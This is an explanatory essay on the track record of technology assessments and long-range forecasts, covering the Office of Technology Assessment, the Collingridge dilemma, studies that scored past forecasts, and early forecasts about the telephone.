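# How well past technology assessments predicted harms and benefits

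## Technology assessment and how its predictions are judged

A technology assessment is a structured study, usually made for a government, of the likely effects of a technology, including unintended ones. The United States Congress opened an office for such studies in the early 1970s, and several European parliaments later set up similar bodies. Scientists, forecasters and campaigners have made less structured predictions of the same kind for much longer. Many of these predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened, but the comparison takes some care, partly because people can act on a good warning and prevent or reduce the harm it predicted.

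Definitions of technology assessment vary. The *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines it broadly to include the primary, secondary, indirect and delayed interactions of an innovation with society, the environment and the economy. An indirect effect comes through changes in behaviour, markets or institutions rather than from the device itself. For example, the spread of suburbs is an indirect effect of the car, while exhaust fumes are a direct one.

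A technology forecast is narrower than an assessment. It predicts that a technology will exist, improve or spread by some date, and may not mention effects. "Half of new houses will have plastic water pipes within ten years" is a forecast. Assessors would ask how the pipes affect drinking water or plumbers' wages. Anderson (2025), in *Choosing Our Technological Futures*, points out that an assessment needs two forecasts, one of the path the technology will take and one of the social, political and economic changes that go with it. If assessors got the first forecast right six times in ten, and the second six times in ten whenever the first was right, both would be right only 36 per cent of the time. When an assessment fails, it therefore helps to check whether the technology never spread or whether it spread but had different effects.

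### Early warning and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress took up technology assessment because it was short of advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a report by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, traces the history back to 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their expert advice from the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its money. Anderson also describes a new public caution about technology in the 1960s, which some scholars attribute to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides.

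In 1967 Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill to create a board that would identify a technology's undesirable side effects before they became entrenched and inform the public, so that people could remove or reduce them. A fully successful warning would lead people to prevent the harm it predicted, so the prediction would turn out false.

Daddario also published a definition of technology assessment that year. He distinguished it from technological forecasting and sorted consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain. He wanted assessments to emphasize short-term impacts that natural science could measure. He thought changes in values and attitudes were important but too hard to predict, so he left them outside the main focus. An assessor who followed this advice would therefore miss slow social effects.

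At a hearing in 1970, an academic critic told Daddario's subcommittee that technology assessment was "conceptually and practically impossible". The critic argued that human societies were too interconnected for anyone to work out even a technology's past effects, and that the market had guided technology well enough without official help. Other critics feared that assessment would mostly hold innovation back, and joked that its initials stood for "technology arrestment". The National Academy of Engineering had a similar fear at first, but after running feasibility studies with nearly 50 participants, it concluded in 1969 that useful methods existed and that practice would improve them.

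Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, governed the office, and its reports set out options for Congress without recommending any. Over two decades the staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on subjects from missile defence to computers. A full assessment generally took 18 months or longer.

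In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress ended OTA's funding. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, argued that other agencies already did the same work. Critics had complained for years that OTA's reports arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform, and some conservatives saw political bias, especially in its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues instead that OTA lost its funding because too few members of Congress used it.

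Congress's later requests for reports fit that explanation fairly well. If members had wanted the studies and objected only to paying for them twice, they should have turned to the other suppliers and kept using them. Congress asked the National Academies, the country's chartered scientific advisers, for 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with a historical average of about 22 per two-year Congress, but the number returned to the average within four years. The Congressional Research Service calls the reason unclear, and tight budgets or a poor fit between the reports and Congress's needs could also explain the fall.

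Technology assessment continued at other institutions. GAO ran a trial assessment in 2002, on biometric technology for border control, made the function permanent in 2008 and formed a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Dutch government founded a technology assessment organisation in 1986, the European Parliament set up an advisory body at the end of the 1980s, and the German Bundestag has had an assessment office since 1990. American legislators still try to revive OTA. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that five House members from both parties introduced a bill in late October 2026 to bring it back as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, so it seems closer to a reference service than to the old OTA.

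### Four outcomes of a warning

Suppose an agency assesses a new kind of plastic water pipe. Each harm it predicts or fails to predict can have one of four outcomes, and predicted benefits have four corresponding outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Invented example | Matching outcome for a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Assessors predict a harm, people take at least some action, and the harm still occurs | Assessors predict that joints will crack in hard frost. Towns stock spare joints, and the joints crack in the first cold winter | Correct promise: the predicted benefit arrives |
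| Missed harm | A harm occurs that assessors did not predict, or that they predicted and nobody acted on | The plastic leaches a chemical into the water that nobody thought to test for | Missed benefit: a benefit arrives that nobody predicted |
| False alarm | Assessors predict a harm, and later evidence shows that the risk was not real | Assessors predict that rats will gnaw through the pipe. Rats turn out to ignore it | False promise: the technology cannot deliver the predicted benefit |
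| Averted harm | Assessors predict a harm, people act on the prediction, and for that reason the harm does not occur | Assessors predict bursts at high pressure. Towns fit pressure valves, and the pipes hold | Self-fulfilling promise: the benefit arrives because the prediction drew money and effort |

A harm may be described as "missed" because assessors failed to foresee it, or because they foresaw it and the people who read their assessment didn't act on the warning. For example, if a water pipe leaches chemicals, the assessors may have failed to predict the leaching, or they may have predicted it and the water company laid the pipe anyway. Anyone judging foresight has to separate these cases, since better science would help with the first and do little for the second.

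A harder problem is distinguishing false alarms from averted harms, since in both cases assessors predicted harm that did not occur. How an analyst classifies these cases can greatly change the measured accuracy. If 40 of 100 warnings come true and the other 60 are all false alarms, the assessors were right 40 per cent of the time. If people averted 30 of those 60 predicted harms, the figure is 70 per cent.

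If a predicted harm does not occur after people act on a warning, the action may have prevented it or the warning may have been exaggerated. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what would have happened without the action, such as results from a town that never fitted the valves or from a laboratory test of the pipe at high pressure. Without such evidence, the prediction should be labelled "unknown".

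Acting on a warning tends to make the prediction look wrong, while investing in a promised benefit tends to make the prediction look right. A simple count of hits and misses will therefore make optimists look somewhat more accurate than they were. False alarms also do harm that is easy to overlook. A town that bans the pipe for fear of rats loses whatever the pipe would have saved it.

### Why scoring is hard

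Most assessors did not write their predictions to be checked later. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 called for "probable" impacts, and GAO describes its own assessments as highlighting "potential" effects over the short, medium and long term. Neither word requires assessors to give a number or a year. If they write that a pipe "may affect water quality in some areas", almost any later finding will be consistent with that statement, including a finding of no effect. Two careful readers can therefore score the same statement differently without either being wrong.

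Stated probabilities would make predictions easier to judge, but only when there are many of them. If an assessor gives each of 50 separate harms a 10 per cent chance, about five should occur. If a single harm doesn't occur, that tells us very little about whether 10 per cent was right, and even less about whether the precaution was sensible. A harm that would cost $1 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of happening carries an expected loss of $100 million. Spending $5 million to prevent it is worthwhile, even though the money will later look wasted nine times out of ten.

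Predictions without dates are also hard to judge. If a prediction that a technology will put plumbers out of work has no deadline, it can never be proved wrong, because its defenders can always ask for more time. A critic can also call it wrong too early.

Offering policy options creates a further difficulty peculiar to government assessments. OTA's staff would describe what might follow from each policy Congress could choose. Congress then chose one, or none, and the predictions for the rest could not be tested. Even the predictions for the chosen policy are hard to judge, because the technology is rarely the only cause of what follows. Daddario conceded in 1967 that the further ahead an assessment looks, the more its derivative effects will have many other causes. The critic of 1970 held a similar view, and thought that even hindsight could not separate those causes.

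Researchers in the 1970s tried to address some of these problems with retrospective technology assessment. As Anderson describes it, a team took a technology whose history was already known, assessed its early years using only the information available at the time, and asked whether the result would have been useful to policymakers. A team studying nuclear power, for example, could ask whether an early assessment would have identified the lack of long-term storage for radioactive waste. This work brought historians into the field, and at least one prominent historian, the medievalist Lynn White Jr., questioned whether technology assessment was feasible at all. Researchers using this method also know how the technology turned out, which probably sometimes influences which old documents they consider important. A prediction written down beforehand is better evidence, even when it is poorly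 worded.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is a separate obstacle. The standard account comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Avoiding a technology's harms requires knowledge of the harm and the power to change course, and Collingridge argued that people rarely have both at once. Early on, they can easily alter the technology but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are plain, factories, laws and habits have grown up around the technology and made it hard to change.

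The manufacturer of the water pipe could change the plastic in response to a memo before the first sale, but once two million houses have the pipe, replacing it means digging up streets.

A little evidence suggests that assessments tended to arrive late. In 1975 Ronald May, who chaired the American Bar Association's section on science and technology, reported on a survey of assessments conducted for the National Science Foundation. Only about one in ten had begun because somebody had developed a new technology and wanted to know its impact. The rest began with a problem. Starting from a problem doesn't fit the usual idea of "early warning", though such a study can still look ahead, and the survey covers only the early years of the field.

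Collingridge saw ways to control technology despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect the rest of his work, much of which concerns how to choose technologies when prediction is poor. He advised preferring decisions that people can reverse, which means keeping several options open, watching for errors after the choice is made, and favouring technologies with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

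Collingridge also described how a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. In what he called the "hedging circle", energy planners expect demand to grow and build generous supply to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand grows as predicted. Anyone checking the forecast later would judge it correct.

Genus and Stirling report that some critics find Collingridge's account too simple because it treats technology and society as separate and leaves out the long middle period in which engineers and users are still working out what a device is for. At that stage, people may know enough to intervene sensibly while the technology is still easy enough to change. This seems a fair correction to the idea of two sharply divided phases, but Collingridge's main point still holds, since a technology can become hard to change before people understand its effects.

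Collingridge saw that the first half of the dilemma also has a partial way out. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody knows enough about one new technology, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes. Forecasters call such a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and the frequency of some result within it a base rate.

### The argument from past technologies

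A common argument is that advanced AI will probably turn out fine because earlier technologies also raised fears of disaster and turned out fine. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and can act with little supervision. Whether the record supports this inference depends first on how many of the feared disasters were false alarms and how many were prevented because people acted on the warnings.

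## Studies that scored large sets of technology forecasts

Researchers have collected and checked old technology forecasts since at least the 1970s. Success rates in the main studies range from 14 per cent to 89 per cent, and much of that spread seems to come from what the researchers counted as a success. Nearly all the studies scored whether a technology arrived, which is easier to check than whether anyone foresaw its harms but is only part of what an assessor needs to know.

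### Whether the technology arrived

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002) assessed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent passed. The panel gave some of its best ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

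Accuracy differed widely between fields. When Albright sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields, about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, while in no other field were much more than half correct. His explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test that also scored timing. They took their sample from a project for the US Department of Defense with 310 verified forecasts. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. The horizon is the number of years between making the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has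 a horizon of ten years, so the event has to happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1967 for 2000 has a wider margin of about ten years on either side.

By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer-range ones. The same team then enlarged the sample, and one member, Carie Mullins, reported the result in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises her report. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Shorter-range forecasts again succeeded more often.

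Mullins ran a third study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts. The study kept the 30 per cent rule but included only forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy had chosen. Her team extracted 769 forecasts and verified 435, of which 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology forecasts (47 of 128), 41 per cent for population forecasts and 18 per cent for economic forecasts.

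Unlike the earlier studies, this one found no decline in accuracy for longer forecasts. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time and those of more than twenty years 36 per cent. The rule gives longer forecasts a wider window, which probably helps them, but Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep drop. The choice of documents probably explains some of the difference. It would be unwise to quote either 14 per cent or 36 per cent as the general accuracy of long-range forecasting.

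*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest scores. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including one novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, counting tested prototypes as well as products on sale or in experimental use. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. The success rate was 81 per cent if forecasts that were at least half true count as successes, and 89 per cent if a forecast only had to point to a line of research that is still active and promising.

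This test is far easier to pass than the 30 per cent rule. If a forecast made in 1996 said that armies would have a certain drone by 2020, and the drone appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit. The same forecast fails under the 30 per cent rule, which would not accept a drone that appeared before about 2013. The Army researchers chose their test because they wanted to know what would be available if a war broke out, and early arrival does no harm for that purpose. But because the tests differ, the scores of 76 per cent and 14 per cent don't show that military forecasters are five times better.

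Kott and Perconti's list includes two forecasts, from writers who disagreed, that cannot both be entirely right: that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, and that no laser weapons will be available on ground or air platforms. Kott and Perconti also rewrote hedged statements as plain ones, so that "possible, if sufficient progress is made" became "will be available".

Across the studies, forecasts about computing tended to be more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. In the military set, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not determine why from their data. Together with Albright's 80 per cent, these results are decent evidence that some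 technologies are easier to forecast than others, and that we can infer little about forecasts of new drugs or aircraft from a good record in computing.

### Two scores for one book

*The Year 2000* is a useful check on all this, because both Albright and Mullins scored it.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
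| Mullins | 32 | Event within 30 per cent of the horizon | 38% (12 of 32) |

Both figures are defensible, although Mullins's test was stricter about dates and her sample was much smaller.

The two scorers judged different sets of predictions. Albright used the book's list of 100 innovations. The book also contains 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which would probably lower the rate if included.

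Mullins also drew forecasts from the rest of the book, including some about population and the labour force. Three of these failed because Kahn and Wiener had predicted levels for 2000 that, according to the verifiers, the world had reached in 1965, 1968 and 1969. The first of those dates is earlier than the book. The forecasters may not have known the current statistics, but it seems at least as likely that they and the verifiers were measuring different things. Without these three, the score rises from 38 to 41 per cent.

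Scorers can disagree much more than this. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked the list Diamandis had cited and rated 7 per cent correct. Other scorers' results fell in between: they found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and judged 52 per cent of his predictions for 2019 outright false.

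### Experts, trends and models

If some forecasting methods are reliably better, an assessor could use only those. Mullins compared five methods that had samples large enough to discuss. Quantitative trend analysis projects numerical trends into the future, and qualitative trend analysis projects trends without using numbers. Models simulate a system such as the world economy. In gaming and scenarios, forecasters work through imagined futures. Expert sourcing means asking specialists what they expect.

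| Method | Documents | Succeeded under the 30 per cent rule | Happened at any time | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 38 of 80 (48%) | 52 of 78 | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 15 of 37 (41%) | 25 of 36 | 7.3 |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 (38%) | 63 of 107 | 5.0 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 4 | 40 of 133 (30%) | 64 of 128 | 6.7 |
| Expert sourcing | 1 | 10 of 61 (16%) | 19 of 58 | 10.1 |

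(The last two columns leave out a few forecasts that missed by more than 23 years, and the average error covers only events that happened.)

Forecasts from quantitative trends were more accurate than those from experts, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance, and also more accurate than those from gaming and scenarios. They were not clearly more accurate than forecasts from models or qualitative trends. Quantitative methods were also the most accurate in the 2013 study. But Fye and colleagues had also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, so experts seemed best at predicting *whether* an event would happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. Mullins's later figures do not support that distinction. Only about a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those that forecasters derived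 from numerical trends.

The table is a poor basis for comparing methods because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Many of the report's forecasts are vague, and some read as though they had come true before 1964. When such forecasts fail, it is more because of their wording than a lack of expertise. For example, the experts predicted that by 1984 the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins's researchers pointed out that soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, and suspected that they were misreading the forecast.

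The trend forecasts came from only three documents, which differ in accuracy more than the methods do. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right, while a report on agriculture by the UN's food agency got 2 of 10. Subject, wording and method vary together, so the data cannot separate their effects. I would read these results differently if several groups had used different methods on the same questions, but none of these studies had that design.

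Mullins also compared each method with a random guess, whose success rate she put at 21 per cent. The calculation treats an event as equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the allowed window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. Averaging this over horizons of 1 to 36 years gives about 21 per cent. This assumes that every event happens at some point in those 59 years, but human hibernation has not happened.

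Mullins concluded that every method did better than guessing, but the results don't support this for experts. Their success rate in the test was 17 per cent, below the 21 per cent for guessing. The test could only have shown that a method was *worse* than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better.

Older evidence also suggests that expertise does little to improve accuracy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Luu, by contrast, thought after reading well-known futurists that the accurate predictors were people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. However, Luu picked the accurate predictors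 from memory, and people tend to remember the experts who were right.

A 2026 study by Sukhayl Niyazov and colleagues, described by HSE University in Moscow, evaluated Japanese surveys in which experts had forecast transport technology. Their medium-term forecasts were often wrong. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that the experts struggled to tell which of several similar technologies, such as battery and hydrogen cars, would succeed commercially. If he is right, knowing the engineering would not have helped them much.

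The other study, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), tests whether more data improves a statistical forecast. It compares two models on 2,393 predictions of technical advances between 2005 and 2023. One model used four measures of a technology's past progress, and the other added twenty indicators about the products on the market. In most years the extra indicators made the forecasts worse, so extending a simple trend is hard to improve on, at least where past progress has been measured. Advances that the larger model rated as highly probable also happened less often than it predicted.

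### How much the scores can teach

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he gives seven reasons for thinking it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

Vague forecasts are hard to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that gave different figures for the actual number, and one of them counted from age 15.

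Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90. There is also usually no baseline to compare their results with. A forecaster can get a perfect score by predicting only obvious things, so a success rate means little unless we know how a simple method, or a poll of educated people, would have done on the same questions. The 2013 and 2018 studies used random guesses instead, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

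Kott and Perconti cite a small study whose results can be usefully compared with chance. In 1981, researchers put together 18 scenarios for mental health care, with nine predicted to happen within thirty years and nine predicted not to. Thirteen of the predictions were right. Random guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The forecasters therefore probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

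Muehlhauser's remaining reasons are weak incentives, weak evidence about causes, and doubtful relevance. Most forecasters had no reason to expect that anyone would check their work. Nobody had assigned forecasting methods at random, so when one method scored better, something else may explain the difference. And forecasts from the 1960s may be a poor guide to the accuracy of today's forecasters who have trained themselves to estimate probabilities. He thinks the political scientist Philip Tetlock's experiments avoid most of these problems, because Tetlock wrote precise questions with fixed answers and planned from the start to score them. But the "long-term" results that Tetlock published in 2005 mostly concern events three to five years away.

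The point about incentives still holds for recent work. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviews attempts to forecast which areas of science will grow, and finds only one line of work that scored its forecasts against an outside standard. In that work, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack tested about 100,000 groups of related papers over three years and published the results in 2020. Their score was the number of correct forecasts divided by the total of correct forecasts, wrong forecasts and missed topics, and it exceeded the required 25 per cent in six of nine fields. They also named ten groups they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score those forecasts once the 2021 data came in, but the 2026 review found no sign that they had.

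Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reads the record more favourably. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong, so he had a stake in the answer. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he reports a study that he asked a small firm, Arb Research, to carry out. Arb scored predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom Karnofsky chose because they were famous for entertaining stories, not for having been right.

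Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and scored predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people already expected. Of the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

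These percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting those as failures lowers Asimov's score from 44 to 35 per cent and Clarke's from 47 to 40. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky didn't always agree with Arb's verdicts.

Karnofsky's main argument is that critics conflate two claims. He accepts the first, that past forecasters were overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their list, and about 45 per cent came true. Karnofsky rejects the second claim, that past forecasters could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, because people who tried seem to have got 40 to 50 per cent of such predictions right, often with little effort.

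The distinction between how often forecasters are right and how well they judge their own confidence matters for warnings in particular. A forecaster who claims to be right 90 per cent of the time but is right only 45 per cent of the time is a bad judge of their own knowledge, but a 45 per cent chance of serious harm is still more than enough reason to take precautions. Karnofsky cannot show that 45 per cent is impressive, and he concedes that there is no clear benchmark and that readers have to look at the predictions and judge for themselves. He and Muehlhauser don't really disagree on that point. The scores are good enough to reject the view that long-range prediction is hopeless, but we cannot use them to decide how much to trust any particular forecast.

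### Predictions of effects

The oldest of these studies, by Wise, probably has the most important result for technology assessment. Wise separated predictions of technological change from predictions of its effects and found that the predictions of effects were significantly less accurate. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true.

Later researchers mostly avoided scoring predictions of a technology's effects. Kott and Perconti argued that scoring impact or adoption mixes up a technology's maturity with market conditions, and recommended scoring readiness alone. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen", on the grounds that nobody can verify them. Both choices make scoring less ambiguous, but they exclude predictions that assessors have to make, such as "because of this pesticide, birds will die".

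Arb labelled each prediction by type, which allows a rough check on Wise. Some predictions concern only what technology would be able to do, and others concern how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the purely technical ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for the others.

| Writer | Technical predictions correct | Predictions about technology and the economy or culture correct |
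|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse on the second kind. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and a prediction about technology and culture is not always a prediction of an effect. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the one Wise found, though these three are a different group and wrote mostly in a later period.

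Audits of environmental impact statements come closer to testing predicted harms. These statements contain predictions of how a particular dam, mine or road will affect its surroundings, which auditors can later check against measurements. Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher (1987) checked roughly 240 forecasts from about 30 American statements. They found few that were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to be proved wrong. Ralf Buckley (1991) examined Australian predictions that gave testable numbers and found that their average accuracy was a little under 50 per cent, where 100 per cent means that the impact matched the prediction exactly. Accuracy was lower where the damage turned out worse than predicted. These audits covered the local effects of familiar kinds of project, and predicting how a new technology will affect a whole society is presumably harder.

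None of these studies measures how often forecasters missed something altogether. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the field, since failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon can be as harmful as predicting one that never comes. The problem is even larger for harms, because a researcher who starts from a list of predictions can find the ones that failed but not the harms that nobody predicted. To find those, a researcher has to start from what a technology actually did and work back to what people had expected.

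## The telephone and the office computer

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked backwards in this way from the telephone. His group collected forecasts of its social effects written between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War, and compared them with a century of experience. Pool published a first account in 1977, in the anthology *The Social Impact of the Telephone*, and a full book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, in 1983. By then Congress's assessment office, OTA, was making similar predictions about computers, and enough time has passed to check some of those too.

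### What people expected of the telephone

Elon University's online history of the telephone lists many of the forecasts in Pool's book. People wrote that the telephone would strengthen democracy, let families move out of the cities, take business from the post office, reduce loneliness, help doctors, the police and criminals, and bring world peace. They also rightly worried about privacy, since switchboard operators and neighbours on shared lines could listen in.

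Some early forecasts were very good. In 1878 Bell wrote from London to the backers of a new telephone company. Most customers then rented telephones in pairs, joined by a private wire. Bell suggested running wires from houses, shops and factories to a central office, much as gas and water pipes already ran under large cities. An operator at the office could then connect any two customers. He expected wires to link the central offices of different cities later. Telephone companies built more or less this system, and Bell's own had 5.8 million telephones by 1910.

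Forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime were wrong. Householders could call the police at once, but criminals could use telephones too. By 1960 nearly four in five American households had a telephone, and over the next ten years the rate of violent crime reported to the police more than doubled. Telephones may not have contributed to that rise, but they clearly had not defeated crime. Pool noticed that these forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing.

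The prediction that the telephone would bring world peace is a reason to trust developers' predictions less. John Carty, chief engineer of the American telephone company AT&T, wrote that a world telephone system would require a common language and join everyone on earth "into one brotherhood".

Many people also expected the telephone to carry entertainment. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, an essay that draws on Pool's anthology, describes how Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 by transmitting Hamlet's soliloquy, not a conversation. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary. Subscribers heard news, share prices and parliamentary reports during the day, and plays and concerts in the evening. More than six thousand people eventually signed up. Telephone broadcasting mostly died out after radio began to offer the same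 service without wires.

It seems a little harsh to mark these forecasts wrong, as a strict scorer would, because people did want news and concerts at home and the forecasters had only picked the wrong device. The Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, made a similar mistake in 1982 when it assessed the effects of electronic information services. It assumed that most people would use teletext and videotex, two now nearly forgotten systems for sending text to television sets, but the Pew Research Center found that much of its report held up. Under Anderson's arithmetic for assessments, a forecast of social effects is useful only when the forecast of the technology is also right, but these two cases suggest that a forecast of what people will want can hold up even when the forecast of the device is wrong.

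### Who made the better forecasts

Pool's group found that the people building the telephone business generally forecast its effects better than outside commentators did. He thought this was because people such as Bell and Theodore Vail, who ran AT&T, had to work out both what the equipment could do and who would pay for it. Outside commentators, such as reformers writing about the end of crime, didn't have to do either.

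Technical knowledge alone does not seem to have been enough to predict the telephone's value. In 1876 William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, declined to buy Bell's patents for $100,000. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent office, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". Both men understood electrical communication about as well as anyone alive. Orton's company sent nearly 20 million telegrams in 1876, so he understandably thought customers wanted telegrams.

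Telephone engineers also misjudged their own customers. Purple Motes' *underestimating intelligence at network edges* (2010) quotes a technical expert of the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, who said in 1891 that automatic equipment could never connect calls satisfactorily because it would depend on "the volition and intelligent action of the subscriber". That year Almon Strowger, an undertaker, patented an automatic switch, and the first automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892. The Bell expert knew the equipment well but underestimated the public's ability to dial.

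There is also reason to discount the developers' successes, because they could build what they had predicted, while journalists who predicted the end of crime could not bring it about. In 1891 Carty wrote that telephony without wires was an interesting possibility, and in 1915 AT&T engineers working under him sent speech across the Atlantic by radio.

Pessimists could also make their forecasts come true. In 1878 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, argued that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He was right, at least for some decades, that the British would use it less, although people now quote his remark as a blunder. By 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people and Britain had fewer than two. The Post Office's own lack of enthusiasm may have been part of the reason, since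 it had turned down Bell's British patent and later ran most of the country's telephones.

Collections of famous bad predictions are not much help in deciding who forecasts well, because their editors leave out the experts who were right. American Heritage takes many of its examples from one such collection. Some of the best stories may not be true. Many histories reproduce a report in which a Western Union committee calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic", but Elon University warns that some people believe the report is apocryphal.

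### Why the effects are hard to establish afterwards

Pool was cautious about his own verdicts. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, meaning that it is hard to tell what effects a technology had, even in hindsight.

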